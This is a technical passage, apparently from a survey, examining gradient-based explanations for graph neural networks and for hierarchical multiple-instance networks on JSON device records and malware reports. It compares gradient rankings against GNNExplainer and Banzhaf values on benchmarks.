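The oxygen bond has the largest absolute gradient, but removing the nitrogen bond changes the score by far the most. The sign of the oxygen bond's derivative is also misleading. Weakening this bond to 0.9 raises the score to 8.58, but removing it lowers the score to 7.5.

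The reduction also matters here. The derivatives in the table are sums over the two directions of each bond. If a program takes absolute values before adding, the oxygen bond gets 3 and the nitrogen bond gets 4.5, which reverses the ranking.

The score is curved because both layers use the same bond. The carbon's value travels to the oxygen and back, which produces the $a^2$ term. Saturation can't be the cause, since this network has no activation functions. He and colleagues prove that in linear networks the gradient and removal agree exactly if each layer has its own copy of the bond. For the oxygen bond, the derivative is 3 in the first layer and −4 in the second. Removing the bond from only the first layer lowers the score by 3, and removing it from only the second raises the score by 4. Neither is the same as removing the bond from the molecule, which removes it from both layers.

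He and colleagues tested how often an edge's derivative changes sign in trained networks as the edge's weight is lowered from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. Few derivatives changed sign when the task was to classify nodes, but almost all did when it was to classify whole graphs, including the molecules in the MUTAG dataset. A sign change makes the derivative at 1 a poor guide to the effect of removing a bond, although the two may still agree.

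Removing a connection has the same weakness as blanking the columns of a table. Cutting one bond in a ring produces a different molecule, perhaps of a kind the network never saw in training.

### GNNExplainer: learning which edges to keep

Ying and colleagues considered gradients unsuitable for graphs, because with inputs of 0 and 1 the gradient can be very large over a very small interval. They also argued that some edges matter only together, for instance when they close a ring. Their program, GNNExplainer, therefore searches for a small set of edges that reproduces the prediction on its own. For one node it works as follows:

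1. It takes the part of the graph that can affect the prediction. In a three-layer GNN, this is everything within three edges of the node.
2. It gives every edge an adjustable number, which a sigmoid function converts to a weight $\omega_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The set of weights is called a mask.
3. It multiplies the entries of $A$ by these weights and runs the trained GNN on the result. The GNN's own parameters stay fixed.
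4. It computes a loss that is low when the GNN still predicts the same class $y$ and the mask is small and close to all-or-nothing.
5. It adjusts the mask by gradient descent to lower the loss, and repeats this for 100 to 300 rounds.
6. It drops the edges with low weights and keeps the connected piece that contains the node.

He and colleagues write the loss as

$$-\log P(y \mid \omega) + \alpha \sum_{i,j} \omega_{ij} + \beta H(\omega)$$

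where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two penalties. The sum penalises large explanations. The entropy $H$ is the average over all edges of $-\omega\log\omega - (1-\omega)\log(1-\omega)$, which is zero when $\omega$ is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes each edge towards a clear yes or no. A similar mask selects node features. Pevný and colleagues also tried the method on JSON trees, and other researchers have learned masks over database columns.

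GNNExplainer also uses gradients, but it computes them at many edge weights between 0 and 1. In the formamide example, if a higher class score means a higher probability, gradient descent without the penalties would move the nitrogen bond's weight towards 1 and the oxygen bond's to 0.75, where the score peaks. The nitrogen bond would therefore rank first, as it does when the bonds are ranked by removal.

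This advantage disappears when the derivative keeps the same sign all the way from 0 to 1. He and colleagues prove that the best weight is then 1 if the derivative is positive and 0 if it is negative, whatever its size. They compared GNNExplainer's masks, which take hundreds of rounds of optimisation, with masks that give an edge 1 if its derivative from a single backward pass is positive and 0 otherwise. The cosine similarity averaged 0.998 for a one-layer network and 0.847 for a four-layer one, so for the simplest networks the optimisation recovered little more than the signs of the derivatives.

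### The gradient baseline on planted motifs

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on four synthetic graphs with planted motifs, small patterns that determine the labels. BA-Shapes attaches 80 five-node "houses" to a random base graph of 300 nodes and adds some random edges. The GNN has to predict whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside all of them. BA-Community joins two such graphs and adds node features. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node rings to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid attaches 80 three-by-three grids instead.

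Ying and colleagues' gradient baseline, GRAD, differentiates the GNN's training loss with respect to the adjacency matrix and the node features. The loss depends on the predicted probability, so this gradient also reflects the scores of rival classes, as it would for an image. To score a method, they checked how well it classified each edge as inside or outside the planted motif. Later papers report the result as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the motif.

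Ying and colleagues reported that GNNExplainer beat the baselines by 17.1 per cent on average and by up to 43.0 per cent on Tree-Grid. The table lists figures from three later papers: *DEGREE* (2023), *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) and *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023), which averaged ten runs.

| Graph | GRAD, in *DEGREE* | GNNExplainer, in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations* | GNNExplainer, in *DEGREE* | GNNExplainer, in *DAG Matters!* |
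|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.882 | 0.925 | 0.832 | 0.742 |
| BA-Community | 0.750 | 0.836 | 0.750 | 0.708 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.905 | 0.948 | 0.862 | 0.540 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.612 | 0.875 | 0.842 | 0.714 |

In the first two columns of figures, GNNExplainer's lead over the gradient is largest on Tree-Grid, where 0.875 is 43.0 per cent more than 0.612, matching the claimed maximum. Its lead on the other three graphs averages 7 per cent. In the last two columns, the gradient matches or beats GNNExplainer on every graph except Tree-Grid. Part of the variation may come from mixing two measures, because the 0.750 and 0.862 in *DEGREE* also appear in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations* as accuracies, not AUCs. Either way, the results on these graphs don't establish that a learned mask beats a gradient in general.

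On MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules labelled as mutagenic or not, *DEGREE* reports scores of 0.787 for the gradient and 0.742 for GNNExplainer. But the right answer is less certain for real molecules. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success that GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings along with the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) objects that carbon rings can't distinguish the two classes because they occur in both. It counts only the two groups as correct, so a highlighted ring is an error.

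### Benchmarks without planted answers

Later benchmarks instead change the graph and measure how the GNN's predictions change. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) compared methods for explaining node classifications on synthetic graphs and ten real datasets. It kept each method's top-ranked edges, up to a fixed number. It tested whether these edges are necessary by measuring how often the prediction changes when they are removed, and whether they are sufficient by measuring how often it changes when the GNN has only these edges.

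Gradient methods did best on the graphs with complex structure, but no method was best on every measure. On the synthetic graphs, personalised PageRank did best. It ranks nodes by how easily a random walk from the target node reaches them, without using the GNN. The important edges on these graphs must therefore mostly be near the target node, so a high score there is weak evidence that a method has found what the network relies on.

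*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which introduces the GraphXAI test suite, kept planted answers but made them more varied, using a generator called ShapeGGen. It reports that eight leading methods failed when the correct explanation was a large subgraph. For molecules, *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) tests gradient methods and learned masks on several GNN designs. It points out that masks are trained to preserve the prediction, not to locate the chemical pattern, and that penalties can push their weights towards being nearly uniform or all-or-nothing.

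*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. The researchers generated about two million explanations with eight methods on ten tasks, explaining 100 predictions per task and dataset. For their main measure, pertinence, they delete edges or replace feature values in order of their scores, then calculate the share of steps at which the output has fallen further than it does with a random order. A random ranking should get about 0.5, or less when there are many ties, since ties count as failures. Each cell gives pertinence for features and then for edges.

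| Task | Absolute gradient | Gradient times input | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify nodes | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.54 |
| Predict a number for nodes | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 0.48 |
| Classify edges | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.54 |
| Predict a number for edges | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 0.97 | 0.60 / 0.60 |

An existing edge has the value 1, so gradient times input equals the signed gradient. If the benchmark's saliency method takes absolute values, as the standard definition does, the two methods differ only in the sign, and dropping it lowers edge pertinence from 0.86 to 0.68 on node classification and from 1.00 to 0.57 on the regression task for nodes. Pertinence counts only decreases in the output. An edge with a large negative derivative works against the prediction, and deleting it early tends to raise the output, so a method that ranks it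 near the top scores lower. Ranking such an edge highly is a fault only if the user wants the evidence for a prediction rather than every edge to which the prediction is sensitive.

The two scores also differ for node features. The product is zero for any feature whose value is zero, while the absolute gradient can be high for a feature the node doesn't have.

GNNExplainer found relevant features fairly well in the classification tasks, but its edge rankings were close to random. It trains its mask by backpropagating through the network, so the explanation Nerini and colleagues give for its weakness, a lack of access to the network's internals, can't be the whole reason. A more likely explanation is the finding that its masks mostly record the sign of each derivative and lose its size. GNNExplainer also took about 0.9 to 2.7 seconds per explanation, compared with at most 0.03 seconds for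 gradient times input.

None of the ten tasks classifies whole graphs. The good results for signed gradients may therefore not carry over to molecules, where He and colleagues found that almost all derivatives change sign between 1 and 0.

### When the planted motif is not the reason

Nerini and colleagues avoid planted motifs because an explanation should describe the model, and the model may have learned something other than the motif. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) had raised this objection to the graphs that Ying and colleagues used. The experimenter knows which motif produced the labels but not how the GNN recognises it. If three edges of a house motif are enough to identify it, a faithful explanation contains only those three, and the benchmark counts the others as missed.

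Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, showed that this happens. They trained three kinds of GNN on four synthetic datasets, and the best network of each kind classified every graph correctly. But three of the datasets have a second solution that ignores the motif's shape. In BA2Motif, for example, graphs with a house average 2.08 connections per node and graphs with a ring average 2, so a GNN can tell them apart by counting connections.

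The researchers then scored the same explanations against two answers, the planted motif and the nodes with more than three connections. The table gives the AUC of integrated gradients on BA2Motif for two of the networks. GIN is a common GNN with trained layers, and GESN repeats a single layer with random, untrained weights.

| Network | Planted motif | Well-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 1.0 | 0.412 |
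| GESN | 0.776 | 1.0 |

The second column suggests that the method was right both times and that GESN had learned to count connections. The method looks worse on GESN when judged by the planted motif alone. The other datasets are less clear. On BA2grid, integrated gradients also favoured well-connected nodes for GIN, while another method pointed to the planted grid. All nodes in BA2grid have the same features, and Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that gradients then mostly reflect how well connected a node is. Their explanation fits the formula that adds up a node's paths to the output.

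Planted answers can still be informative under certain conditions. The network must classify new graphs accurately, because a weak one may be using an unrelated rule. No simpler rule, such as counting edges, should separate the classes. The motif should contain no redundant parts, and trivial rankings such as random edges or PageRank should score badly. Deleting the motif should also change the prediction, while deleting other parts of similar size should not. This last check directly tests whether the model used the ground truth, which *BAGEL* (2022) warns isn't always clear.

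Where these conditions hold, the same methods should score well against planted answers and on behavioural tests. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found a strong positive correlation between the two scores on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules. This supports using planted motifs to rank methods, though it doesn't show that any single explanation is right.

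Faber and colleagues designed new tests with fewer alternative solutions, and He and colleagues repeated two of them. In one, a graph has 10 red nodes, 10 blue nodes and 1,980 grey nodes, and the GNN predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. A one-layer linear network solves this perfectly and is simple enough that we know how it makes each prediction. When it predicts "red", the signed gradient is correctly positive for edges to red nodes, negative for edges to blue nodes and near zero for edges to grey nodes. GNNExplainer gives edges to blue and grey nodes a score of zero, so it can't distinguish evidence against the prediction from irrelevant edges. The absolute gradient distinguishes edges to coloured nodes from edges to grey ones, but can't tell red from blue.

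In the other test, 50 of 1,000 nodes are infected, and a four-layer GNN predicts how many steps a node is from the nearest infection. The planted answer is the shortest path. He and colleagues combined the derivatives along each path through the four layers and chose the path with the highest total relevance. For nodes with only one shortest path, this recovered 99 per cent of the paths exactly. But the planted answer does not fully explain a prediction. A path of three steps shows that an infected node is three steps away, but the prediction "three" also requires that no infected node is closer. A method that gives some importance to the healthy neighbours is therefore not necessarily wrong.

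## JSON device records: scoring the branches of a tree

A JSON record is a tree, a simple kind of graph in which every node except the top one has exactly one parent. Pevný and colleagues trained networks that follow this tree and compute a vector for every branch. They could therefore score a whole branch by differentiating with respect to it, without first scoring tokens and combining those scores into field scores.

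Pevný and colleagues took their main example from the Device ID challenge, a 2019 Kaggle contest. Contestants had to sort devices on local networks into 13 classes, such as audio devices and security cameras, using information that a scanning program had collected. The record for one device, a Sonos loudspeaker, contains its hardware address (`mac`), its network address (`ip`), a list of open ports (`services`) and a list of what the device announced about itself (`upnp`), including its manufacturer and model name.

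As an explanation, the researchers wanted the smallest part of the record that the network still puts in the same class. For the loudspeaker, this could be a single field:

```
{"upnp": [{"manufacturer": "Sonos, Inc."}]}
```

The gradient is not the explanation here. It only ranks the branches, so that a search program knows which ones to try first.

### The schema

Before training, a program reads all the records and builds a schema, which lists every kind of node that occurs in the data. For a dictionary, it collects every key that any record uses. For a list, it pools the items from all the records and builds one schema for them, so every port of every device belongs to the same node of the schema. For a single value, it stores the type.

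The schema also holds statistics. These are the lists in the 57,906 device records, with percentages and averages worked out from the published counts:

| List | Contents | Records that have it | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| `services` | Open ports | 86% | 5.7 |
| `mdns_services` | Services announced by name | 53% | 2.5 |
| `ssdp` | Discovery messages | 44% | 15.6 |
| `upnp` | Self-descriptions | 40% | 1.6 |
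| `dhcp` | Requests for a network address | 23% | 1.0 |

According to CTUAvastLab, which publishes the software, the program counts at most 10,000 different values per field by default. The schema therefore lists the number of hardware addresses only as "10000+".

### A network in the shape of the schema

Hierarchical multiple-instance learning (HMIL) builds a neural network with the same structure as the schema. In multiple-instance learning, each example is a bag of items, and in the hierarchical version an item can contain bags. *Malicious Internet Entity Detection Using Local Graph Inference* (2024) defines such data recursively. A vector of numbers is a sample, and so is a bag of samples with the same schema or a tuple of any samples.

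The network computes a vector $h(n)$ for each node $n$ from the vectors of its children:

$$h(n) = \mathop{A}_{c\, \in\, \text{children}(n)} \varphi_c\big(h(c)\big)$$

Here $\varphi_c$ is a small trained layer and $A$ is an aggregation that merges the children into one vector. Nodes in the same place in the schema share layers, so the network processes every service in the same way.

Single values have no children, so the software encodes them directly. Numbers stay as they are. String fields with fewer than about 100 different values become one-hot vectors. For other strings, the software counts trigrams, which are runs of three characters. For example, "Sonos" contains "Son", "ono" and "nos". The software groups the counts into 2,053 buckets, putting trigram number $i$ in bucket $i \bmod 2053$. With 100 different characters there are a million possible trigrams, so about 490 of them share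 each bucket.

In the main experiment, almost every layer had five ReLU units. For the invented Acme device from the beginning, which has a manufacturer, an uptime and two services, the computation would run as follows:

1. A layer turns each encoded value, such as the port 80 or the protocol "tcp", into five numbers.
2. For each service, the network joins the five numbers for the port and the five for the protocol into a vector of ten. Another layer reduces these to five.
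3. The network passes each service through one more layer. It then takes the mean and the maximum over the two services, separately for each of the five positions. This gives ten numbers, which a layer again reduces to five.
4. At the top, the network joins the vectors for `manufacturer`, `services` and `uptime_hours` in a fixed order. A layer reduces these 15 numbers to five.
5. A final network with two layers turns these five numbers into two class scores.

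If the record had no `services` key, the network would use a default vector in place of that branch's embedding. It learns a separate default for every key during training, so a missing key doesn't have to be treated as zero.

The network combines list items by taking their mean and maximum, so their order doesn't affect the result. Mandlík, Račinský and colleagues (2021) report in *Mill.jl and JsonGrinder.jl* that using both works best in practice, and that the gains from networks that use the order never justified the extra computation. Their networks are accurate enough to be worth explaining. On the device data, the default network had an accuracy of 93.2 per cent and a tuned version 97.1 per cent, compared with 96.7 per cent for a competing approach.

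### The score of a branch

For a record $s$ and one of its subtrees $c$, meaning a node with everything below it, Pevný and colleagues take the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the subtree's embedding, add them up and take the absolute value of the sum:

$$g = \frac{\partial f(h(s))}{\partial h(c)}, \qquad \text{grad}(c) = \left|\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i\right|$$

The embedding has $m$ numbers, and $f$ is the network's confidence in the class. One backward pass gives a score for every subtree, from a single port to the whole `upnp` list.

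In the experiments, the confidence is the probability of the positive class minus that of the negative class. Its derivative is not quite the derivative of a class score, but with two classes it ranks the subtrees in the same order as the derivative of the difference between the two class scores.

Pevný and colleagues tested the formula only on how well it guides a search. The properties below follow from the formula and the network's design, and are not findings of their paper.

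The formula takes the absolute value after the sum, so positive and negative derivatives cancel. A subtree with the gradient $(3, -3)$ scores 0, while one with $(1, 1)$ scores 2. Scoring by the length of the gradient would reverse the order, giving the first subtree 4.2 and the second 1.4. A signed average also ranked BERT's tokens badly when Bastings and colleagues tested it. Taking the absolute value afterwards gives branches with large negative sums a high score, but it doesn't prevent the cancellation.

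**One-hot fields.** As with DNA letters, the derivatives of a one-hot field all contain the same arbitrary constant, which has no effect on the predictions. The sum of the derivatives is the number of categories times their mean. The correction for DNA subtracts that mean, so every one-hot field would then score 0.

Suppose the derivatives are 2 for "tcp" and −1 for "udp". The estimated effect of swapping one for the other is 3, but the field's score is their sum, 1, and a different constant added to both derivatives could make it 0 or 100. The software may also include an untrained position in the sum. In CTUAvastLab's *Creating an Extractor*, a field with three known categories becomes a vector of length 4, which leaves one position for unknown values.

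The score can still be useful in practice, because training changes the weights of a decisive value a lot, and the sum probably changes with them. Branches further up the tree don't have this problem because their embeddings are not one-hot.

The scores of `upnp` and `services` are hard to compare because the scale of each branch's embedding is arbitrary. If we multiply the embedding of `upnp` by ten and divide the next layer's weights on it by ten, the predictions stay the same. A network of ReLU units can do this exactly. But the derivatives with respect to the embedding are also divided by ten, and so is the score of `upnp`. The same problem arises when comparing income with age in a table where each column has an arbitrary unit. Comparing two items in the same list is fairer because they share their layers and have the same scale.

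For single numbers, the unit of the data sets the scale of the score. A port, for example, can be any number up to 65,535, and its score is the effect of increasing it by one.

**Lists.** The mean over $n$ items divides the gradient by $n$, while the maximum passes all of its gradient to the item with the largest value. Consider three services with embeddings of only two numbers. Suppose the derivatives with respect to the mean are $(0.6, 0.3)$ and those with respect to the maximum are $(0.5, -0.2)$:

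| Service | Embedding | Gradient from the mean | Gradient from the maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, 0) | 0.8 |
| B | (2, 4) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0, −0.2) | 0.1 |
| C | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0, 0) | 0.3 |

C ranks above B, although B supplies one of the two maxima and C supplies neither. B's two gradients partly cancel.

Dividing by $n$ is reasonable, since one item among many has less effect on a mean, but it puts items from long lists at a disadvantage when the ranking covers the whole record. On average, the mean divides the gradient by about 16 for a discovery message in `ssdp` and by less than 2 for a self-description in `upnp`. The maximum does not make up for this, because the embeddings have five numbers and at most five items can supply a maximum unless there are ties. In a list of 16 messages without ties, at least 11 therefore get a gradient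 only through the mean. If two identical items tie, removing either one leaves the maximum unchanged, but the backward pass may give one of them all of the gradient.

The default vectors offer an alternative for the branches of a dictionary. If a branch has the embedding $e$ and the default for its key is $d$, the first-order estimate of what the branch contributes is

$$g \cdot (e - d)$$

For $g = (3, -3)$, $e = (2, 0)$ and $d = (0, 1)$, this is $6 + 3 = 9$, although the published score is 0. The estimate does not depend on the scale of the embedding, because $g$ shrinks by the same factor that $e$ and $d$ grow. It is the gradient times the difference from a baseline, and here the network has learned a suitable baseline for every key, which ordinary tables don't provide. But removing a branch is a large change, and the gradient may not stay the same between the full record and the record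 without the branch.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient part

After ranking the elements, the program starts with an empty record and adds them one at a time, highest score first. It runs the network after each addition and stops when the confidence reaches a threshold, which in the experiment was 0.9 times the confidence for the full record. If the network gave the full record a 99 per cent probability of being positive, its confidence was $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$ and the threshold was 0.882, which corresponds to a probability of about 94 per cent. Pevný and colleagues found that lower thresholds gave noisy explanations that often missed the right fields.

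Greedy addition needs no ranking. At each step it tries every remaining element and keeps the one that raises the confidence most. In a record with 100 nodes, choosing five elements this way takes $100 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96 = 490$ runs of the network, compared with five when a ranking already exists.

A poor ranking adds unnecessary elements. Random removal then goes through the selected elements in random order and deletes any that aren't needed to keep the network's confidence above the threshold. It repeats this until it can't delete any more. Suppose the ranking put `mac` first, `services` second and `manufacturer` third, and the confidence reached the threshold only with the third. If `manufacturer` is enough by itself, random removal deletes the other two, and the final explanation is the same as if the ranking had been perfect.

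The result is minimal only in the sense that no single element can be removed, so a different set might be smaller. If several sets are sufficient, another random order can produce a different explanation, so the explanation a user gets is not necessarily the only reason for the prediction. An optional last step, fine-tuning, tries to find a smaller set by greedily adding up to five elements and then removing the least useful ones.

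A tree complicates the search, because a field has no effect unless all the nodes above it are also present. Pevný and colleagues compared three ways of dealing with this:

- Flat search treats every node as a separate element. It might add `manufacturer` long before it adds the `upnp` list that contains it, and until then the field does nothing. At the end, the program discards any nodes without a connection to the top.
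- Leaf search selects only single values and automatically includes everything above them.
- Level-by-level search begins with the top-level keys, each with everything below it, and looks for the smallest set of keys that keeps the confidence above the threshold. It then does the same with the children of the selected keys, and so on down the tree.

For the loudspeaker, level-by-level search might keep only `upnp` at the top level, which removes all the open ports without examining any of them. On the next level it might keep one of the two self-descriptions, and then one field in that description. The next level always has a solution, because all the children together have already passed the test.

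The drawback is that the program can't undo a choice made higher in the tree. It would select one key over two, even if the one key needs three fields below it and the two keys need only one each.

### The Banzhaf estimate

The main alternative to the gradient ranking was an estimate of Banzhaf values. The program makes 200 random versions of the record, keeping or dropping each node with equal probability, and runs the network on each version. A node's score is the network's average confidence on the versions that include the node minus its average confidence on those that don't. Pevný and colleagues also tried Shapley values, which made a negligible difference.

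This method removes real parts of the record instead of estimating the effect of a tiny change to an embedding. Its scores therefore don't depend on the scale of the embeddings, and it also works for models without derivatives. However, it requires 200 runs of the network per record, and the scores have some random variation.

*Breaking down the importance of explainability in machine learning*, a blog post by Somol, Pevný and Gardner from the security company Avast, uses a device from the same contest as an illustration. The hardware address had by far the highest Banzhaf value, followed by two open ports. The network address came last. This ranking is plausible because the first half of a hardware address identifies the manufacturer, while a router can give almost any device the same local network address.

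Deep fields are harder to estimate. The field `manufacturer` has an effect only if `upnp`, the list item and the field itself are all present, which happens in one in eight versions, or about 25 of the 200. A combination of five fields with three nodes above them would be complete in only one in 256. In that case, the estimate can work only if the network also responds to parts of the combination.

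### Planted concepts

To measure how well the rankings work, Pevný and colleagues generated records whose deciding fields they knew. They started from three real datasets: the device records, the test results of 500 hepatitis patients, and descriptions of 188 molecules tested for whether they cause mutations. The schema of each dataset stores how often each value and each list length occurs, so a program could generate new records with similar statistics. The researchers then inserted a concept, a set of fields with particular values that makes a record positive.

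There were seven kinds of concept. Three needed the record to have one field, two fields together or five fields together. The other four allowed alternatives: either of two fields, any of five fields, either of two pairs, or either of two groups of five. The researchers generated 20 datasets for each kind of concept from each of the three sources, or $7 \times 3 \times 20 = 420$ datasets. The paper's main text gives 20,000 records per dataset, with 1,000 of them explained, but its appendix gives 10,000 records, with 100 explained.

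A planted answer is useful only if the network relies on it, as the graph benchmarks showed. Pevný and colleagues trained ten networks for each dataset. They kept one that classified an empty record as negative and recognised the concepts, when shown alone, with the highest average confidence, typically above 0.9. This is a better safeguard than checking only accuracy, because a network that had learned only an unrelated pattern would not recognise the concept by itself. However, the network might still accept half of the concept.

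The measure was the number of excess leaves, meaning single values in the explanation that are not part of the concept. These are the averages over all the datasets:

| Search | Ranking | Addition only | With random removal | With fine-tuning too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Random order | 22.04 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Flat | GNNExplainer, original settings | 35.89 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Flat | GNNExplainer, tuned | 2.39 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
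| Flat | Gradient | 1.63 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Flat | None (greedy) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Flat | Banzhaf | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Leaves | Random order | 31.44 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Leaves | Gradient | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Leaves | None (greedy) | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Leaves | Banzhaf | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Level by level | Random order | 4.39 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Level by level | GNNExplainer, tuned | 1.79 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
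| Level by level | Gradient | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Level by level | None (greedy) | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Level by level | Banzhaf | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The addition-only column is the best test of the rankings. In flat search, the gradient ranking added 1.63 unnecessary values on average, compared with 22.04 for a random order, so the score does help identify the right fields despite its weaknesses. The gradient ranking also did better than GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges of the tree and, with its original settings, did worse than a random order. Banzhaf values did best, adding 0.34 unnecessary values on average.

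Searching level by level reduced the gradient's excess from 1.63 to 0.42. Even the random order improved to 4.39, because removing one wrong key near the top also removes everything below it.

Random removal then eliminated most of the remaining differences. In flat search it reduced the excess of the random order from 22.04 to 0.15, or about one unnecessary value in every seven explanations, while the gradient ranking ended at 0.10. So once a program prunes its results, a good ranking hardly improves the explanation and mainly saves time. These records were small, so it saved little. With random removal, flat search took 0.01 seconds per record for the gradient, 0.05 for Banzhaf values and 0.06 for the random order. GNNExplainer took about a second.

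The gradient's advantage over GNNExplainer also disappeared after random removal. The two were equal in flat search, and the tuned GNNExplainer was slightly ahead in level-by-level search, with 0.12 against 0.17. With the gradient, level-by-level search was a little worse than flat search at this stage, presumably because pruning on one level can't correct a wrong choice on the level above.

Counting excess leaves does not penalise missing ones. If a concept needs two fields and the explanation contains only one, the excess is zero. The high threshold makes such omissions less likely, but Pevný and colleagues do not report how many there are. The figures are therefore a better measure of whether explanations exclude irrelevant values than of whether they are complete.

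### When any of several fields is enough

The appendix breaks the results down by concept. The table gives the excess leaves for addition only:

| What makes a record positive | Gradient, flat | Gradient, level by level | Banzhaf, level by level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One field | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Two fields together | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Five fields together | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Either of two fields | 2.37 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
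| Any of five fields | 3.07 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Either of two pairs | 3.00 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Either of two groups of five | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The flat gradient figures average 1.39, not 1.63, so the appendix and the main table probably come from different runs, but the pattern is still clear. When the record needed one particular field, the gradient ranking was nearly perfect, with an excess of 0.07 compared with 22.49 for a random order. When any of five fields was enough, the gradient ranking's excess rose to 3.07. A random order did better on this task than on the first, with an excess of 8.82, because it had more chances to hit a sufficient field early. Banzhaf values had an excess of 0.34 in the same flat search.

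Saturation is a possible cause. If a record contains two fields and either is sufficient, both can get a small gradient and rank below irrelevant fields. Banzhaf values avoid this because some of the random versions contain only one of the two fields, and there that field makes a difference. The smaller excess for two groups of five would also fit this explanation. A record is less likely to contain two complete groups of five fields than two single fields, so saturation should be rarer.

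The flatness would have to be inside the network. A probability close to 1 also makes the gradient small, but it shrinks every subtree's score by the same factor, so their order stays the same unless the scores all round to zero.

For any of five fields, the gradient's excess has a standard error of 0.71, compared with 0.08 for the random order, although the gradient's average is much lower. So the gradient ranking probably worked well in most cases and failed badly in a few. Saturation could cause these failures. A sufficient field with a gradient of zero would come last in the ranking, and the program would add nearly the whole record before reaching it, which is worse than a random order.

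But cancellation in the signed sum could have a similar effect. A network that has to recognise several alternatives with five units per layer may use the same units for different purposes, with derivatives of opposite signs. Banzhaf values would avoid that problem too, so their good results don't show which of the two is the cause. Repeating the experiment with the length of the gradient in place of the signed sum would show how much cancellation matters. Comparing records that contain one alternative with records that contain several would test for saturation. The paper reports neither comparison.

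The concepts with alternatives are probably the most relevant to real devices. In the loudspeaker's record, the word "Sonos" appears in the manufacturer, the model name, the model description and both self-descriptions. Pevný and colleagues acknowledge that real problems are messier than their synthetic data and can allow several alternative explanations.

The paper also shows explanations for two real security cameras. The explanations are short and use different keys. One relies on "hap", short for HomeKit Accessory Protocol, a standard for controlling household devices. For the other camera, GNNExplainer needed many more branches to get the same classification. These examples are easy to read, but nobody knows which fields the network should have used. The paper also tests the methods on much larger malware reports.

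### Later work on explaining HMIL

Later studies of these networks have mostly used methods other than gradients. *Analyzing the execution of malware in a sandbox using hierarchical multiple instance learning*, a thesis from the Czech Technical University, combines Banzhaf values with a search for the smallest subtree. It trains a separate classifier for each of twelve malware signatures, which label particular kinds of suspicious behaviour. Nine of the classifiers had a balanced accuracy above 90 per cent.

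Vereš (2024), in *Vysvětlitelné klasifikátory malwaru* ("Explainable classifiers of malware"), adapted LIME to trees. His method, TreeLIME, fits a logistic regression that approximates the network around one record and uses the regression's coefficients as the importance of each node. The first version treated all the nodes as one flat set, and correlations between them hurt its results. Some correlation is unavoidable in a tree, because a field can have an effect only when its parent is present. Vereš then fitted a separate regression for each level. This greatly improved the results on malware reports from ten classes and made them comparable to those of the best existing methods for HMIL. Splitting the problem by level had similarly helped Pevný and colleagues.

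Outside JSON, *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) studies multiple-instance networks for tissue images, where each image is a bag of small patches. It argues that existing explanation methods either handle only small bags or ignore interactions between items. Gradients can handle large bags, since one backward pass covers any number of items. Interactions are harder for them to capture, because the derivative for one item describes its effect only while the others stay fixed.

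## Malware reports: very large records and fields that are absent

The records in the planted-concept tests were small, so even the slower methods finished within a second or two. Malware reports are a harder test of speed. Cuckoo Sandbox runs a suspicious program on an isolated machine and writes a JSON report of what the program did. Pevný and colleagues trained an HMIL network to separate malware from clean programs using a public collection of these reports, which range from a few kilobytes to a gigabyte. They explained the network's output on 60 randomly chosen reports, which averaged 99,000 nodes each.

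### Time and size on large reports

The table gives averages per report. A backward pass computes derivatives, while a model run computes only the network's output. Every method except the first also prunes its result by random removal.

| Search | Ranking | Seconds | Backward passes | Model runs | Values left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no pruning | GNNExplainer, tuned | 413 | 200 | 984 | 70.24 |
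| Leaves | None (greedy), 43 reports only | 8,375 | 0 | 72,064 | 1.00 |
| Leaves | Banzhaf | 2,689 | 0 | 11,554 | 5.07 |
| Leaves | Gradient | 3,913 | 1 | 19,364 | 9.49 |
| Level by level | GNNExplainer | 731 | 200 | 1,715 | 4.47 |
| Level by level | None (greedy) | 500 | 0 | 170,459 | 1.16 |
| Level by level | Banzhaf | 101 | 0 | 595 | 1.33 |
| Level by level | Gradient | 38 | 1 | 2,686 | 1.56 |

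Level-by-level search with the gradient ranking was the fastest, at 38 seconds, and left 1.56 values on average. The Banzhaf ranking took 101 seconds and left 1.33. The paper gives no standard errors for these figures, so the small difference in the number of values left may be due to chance.

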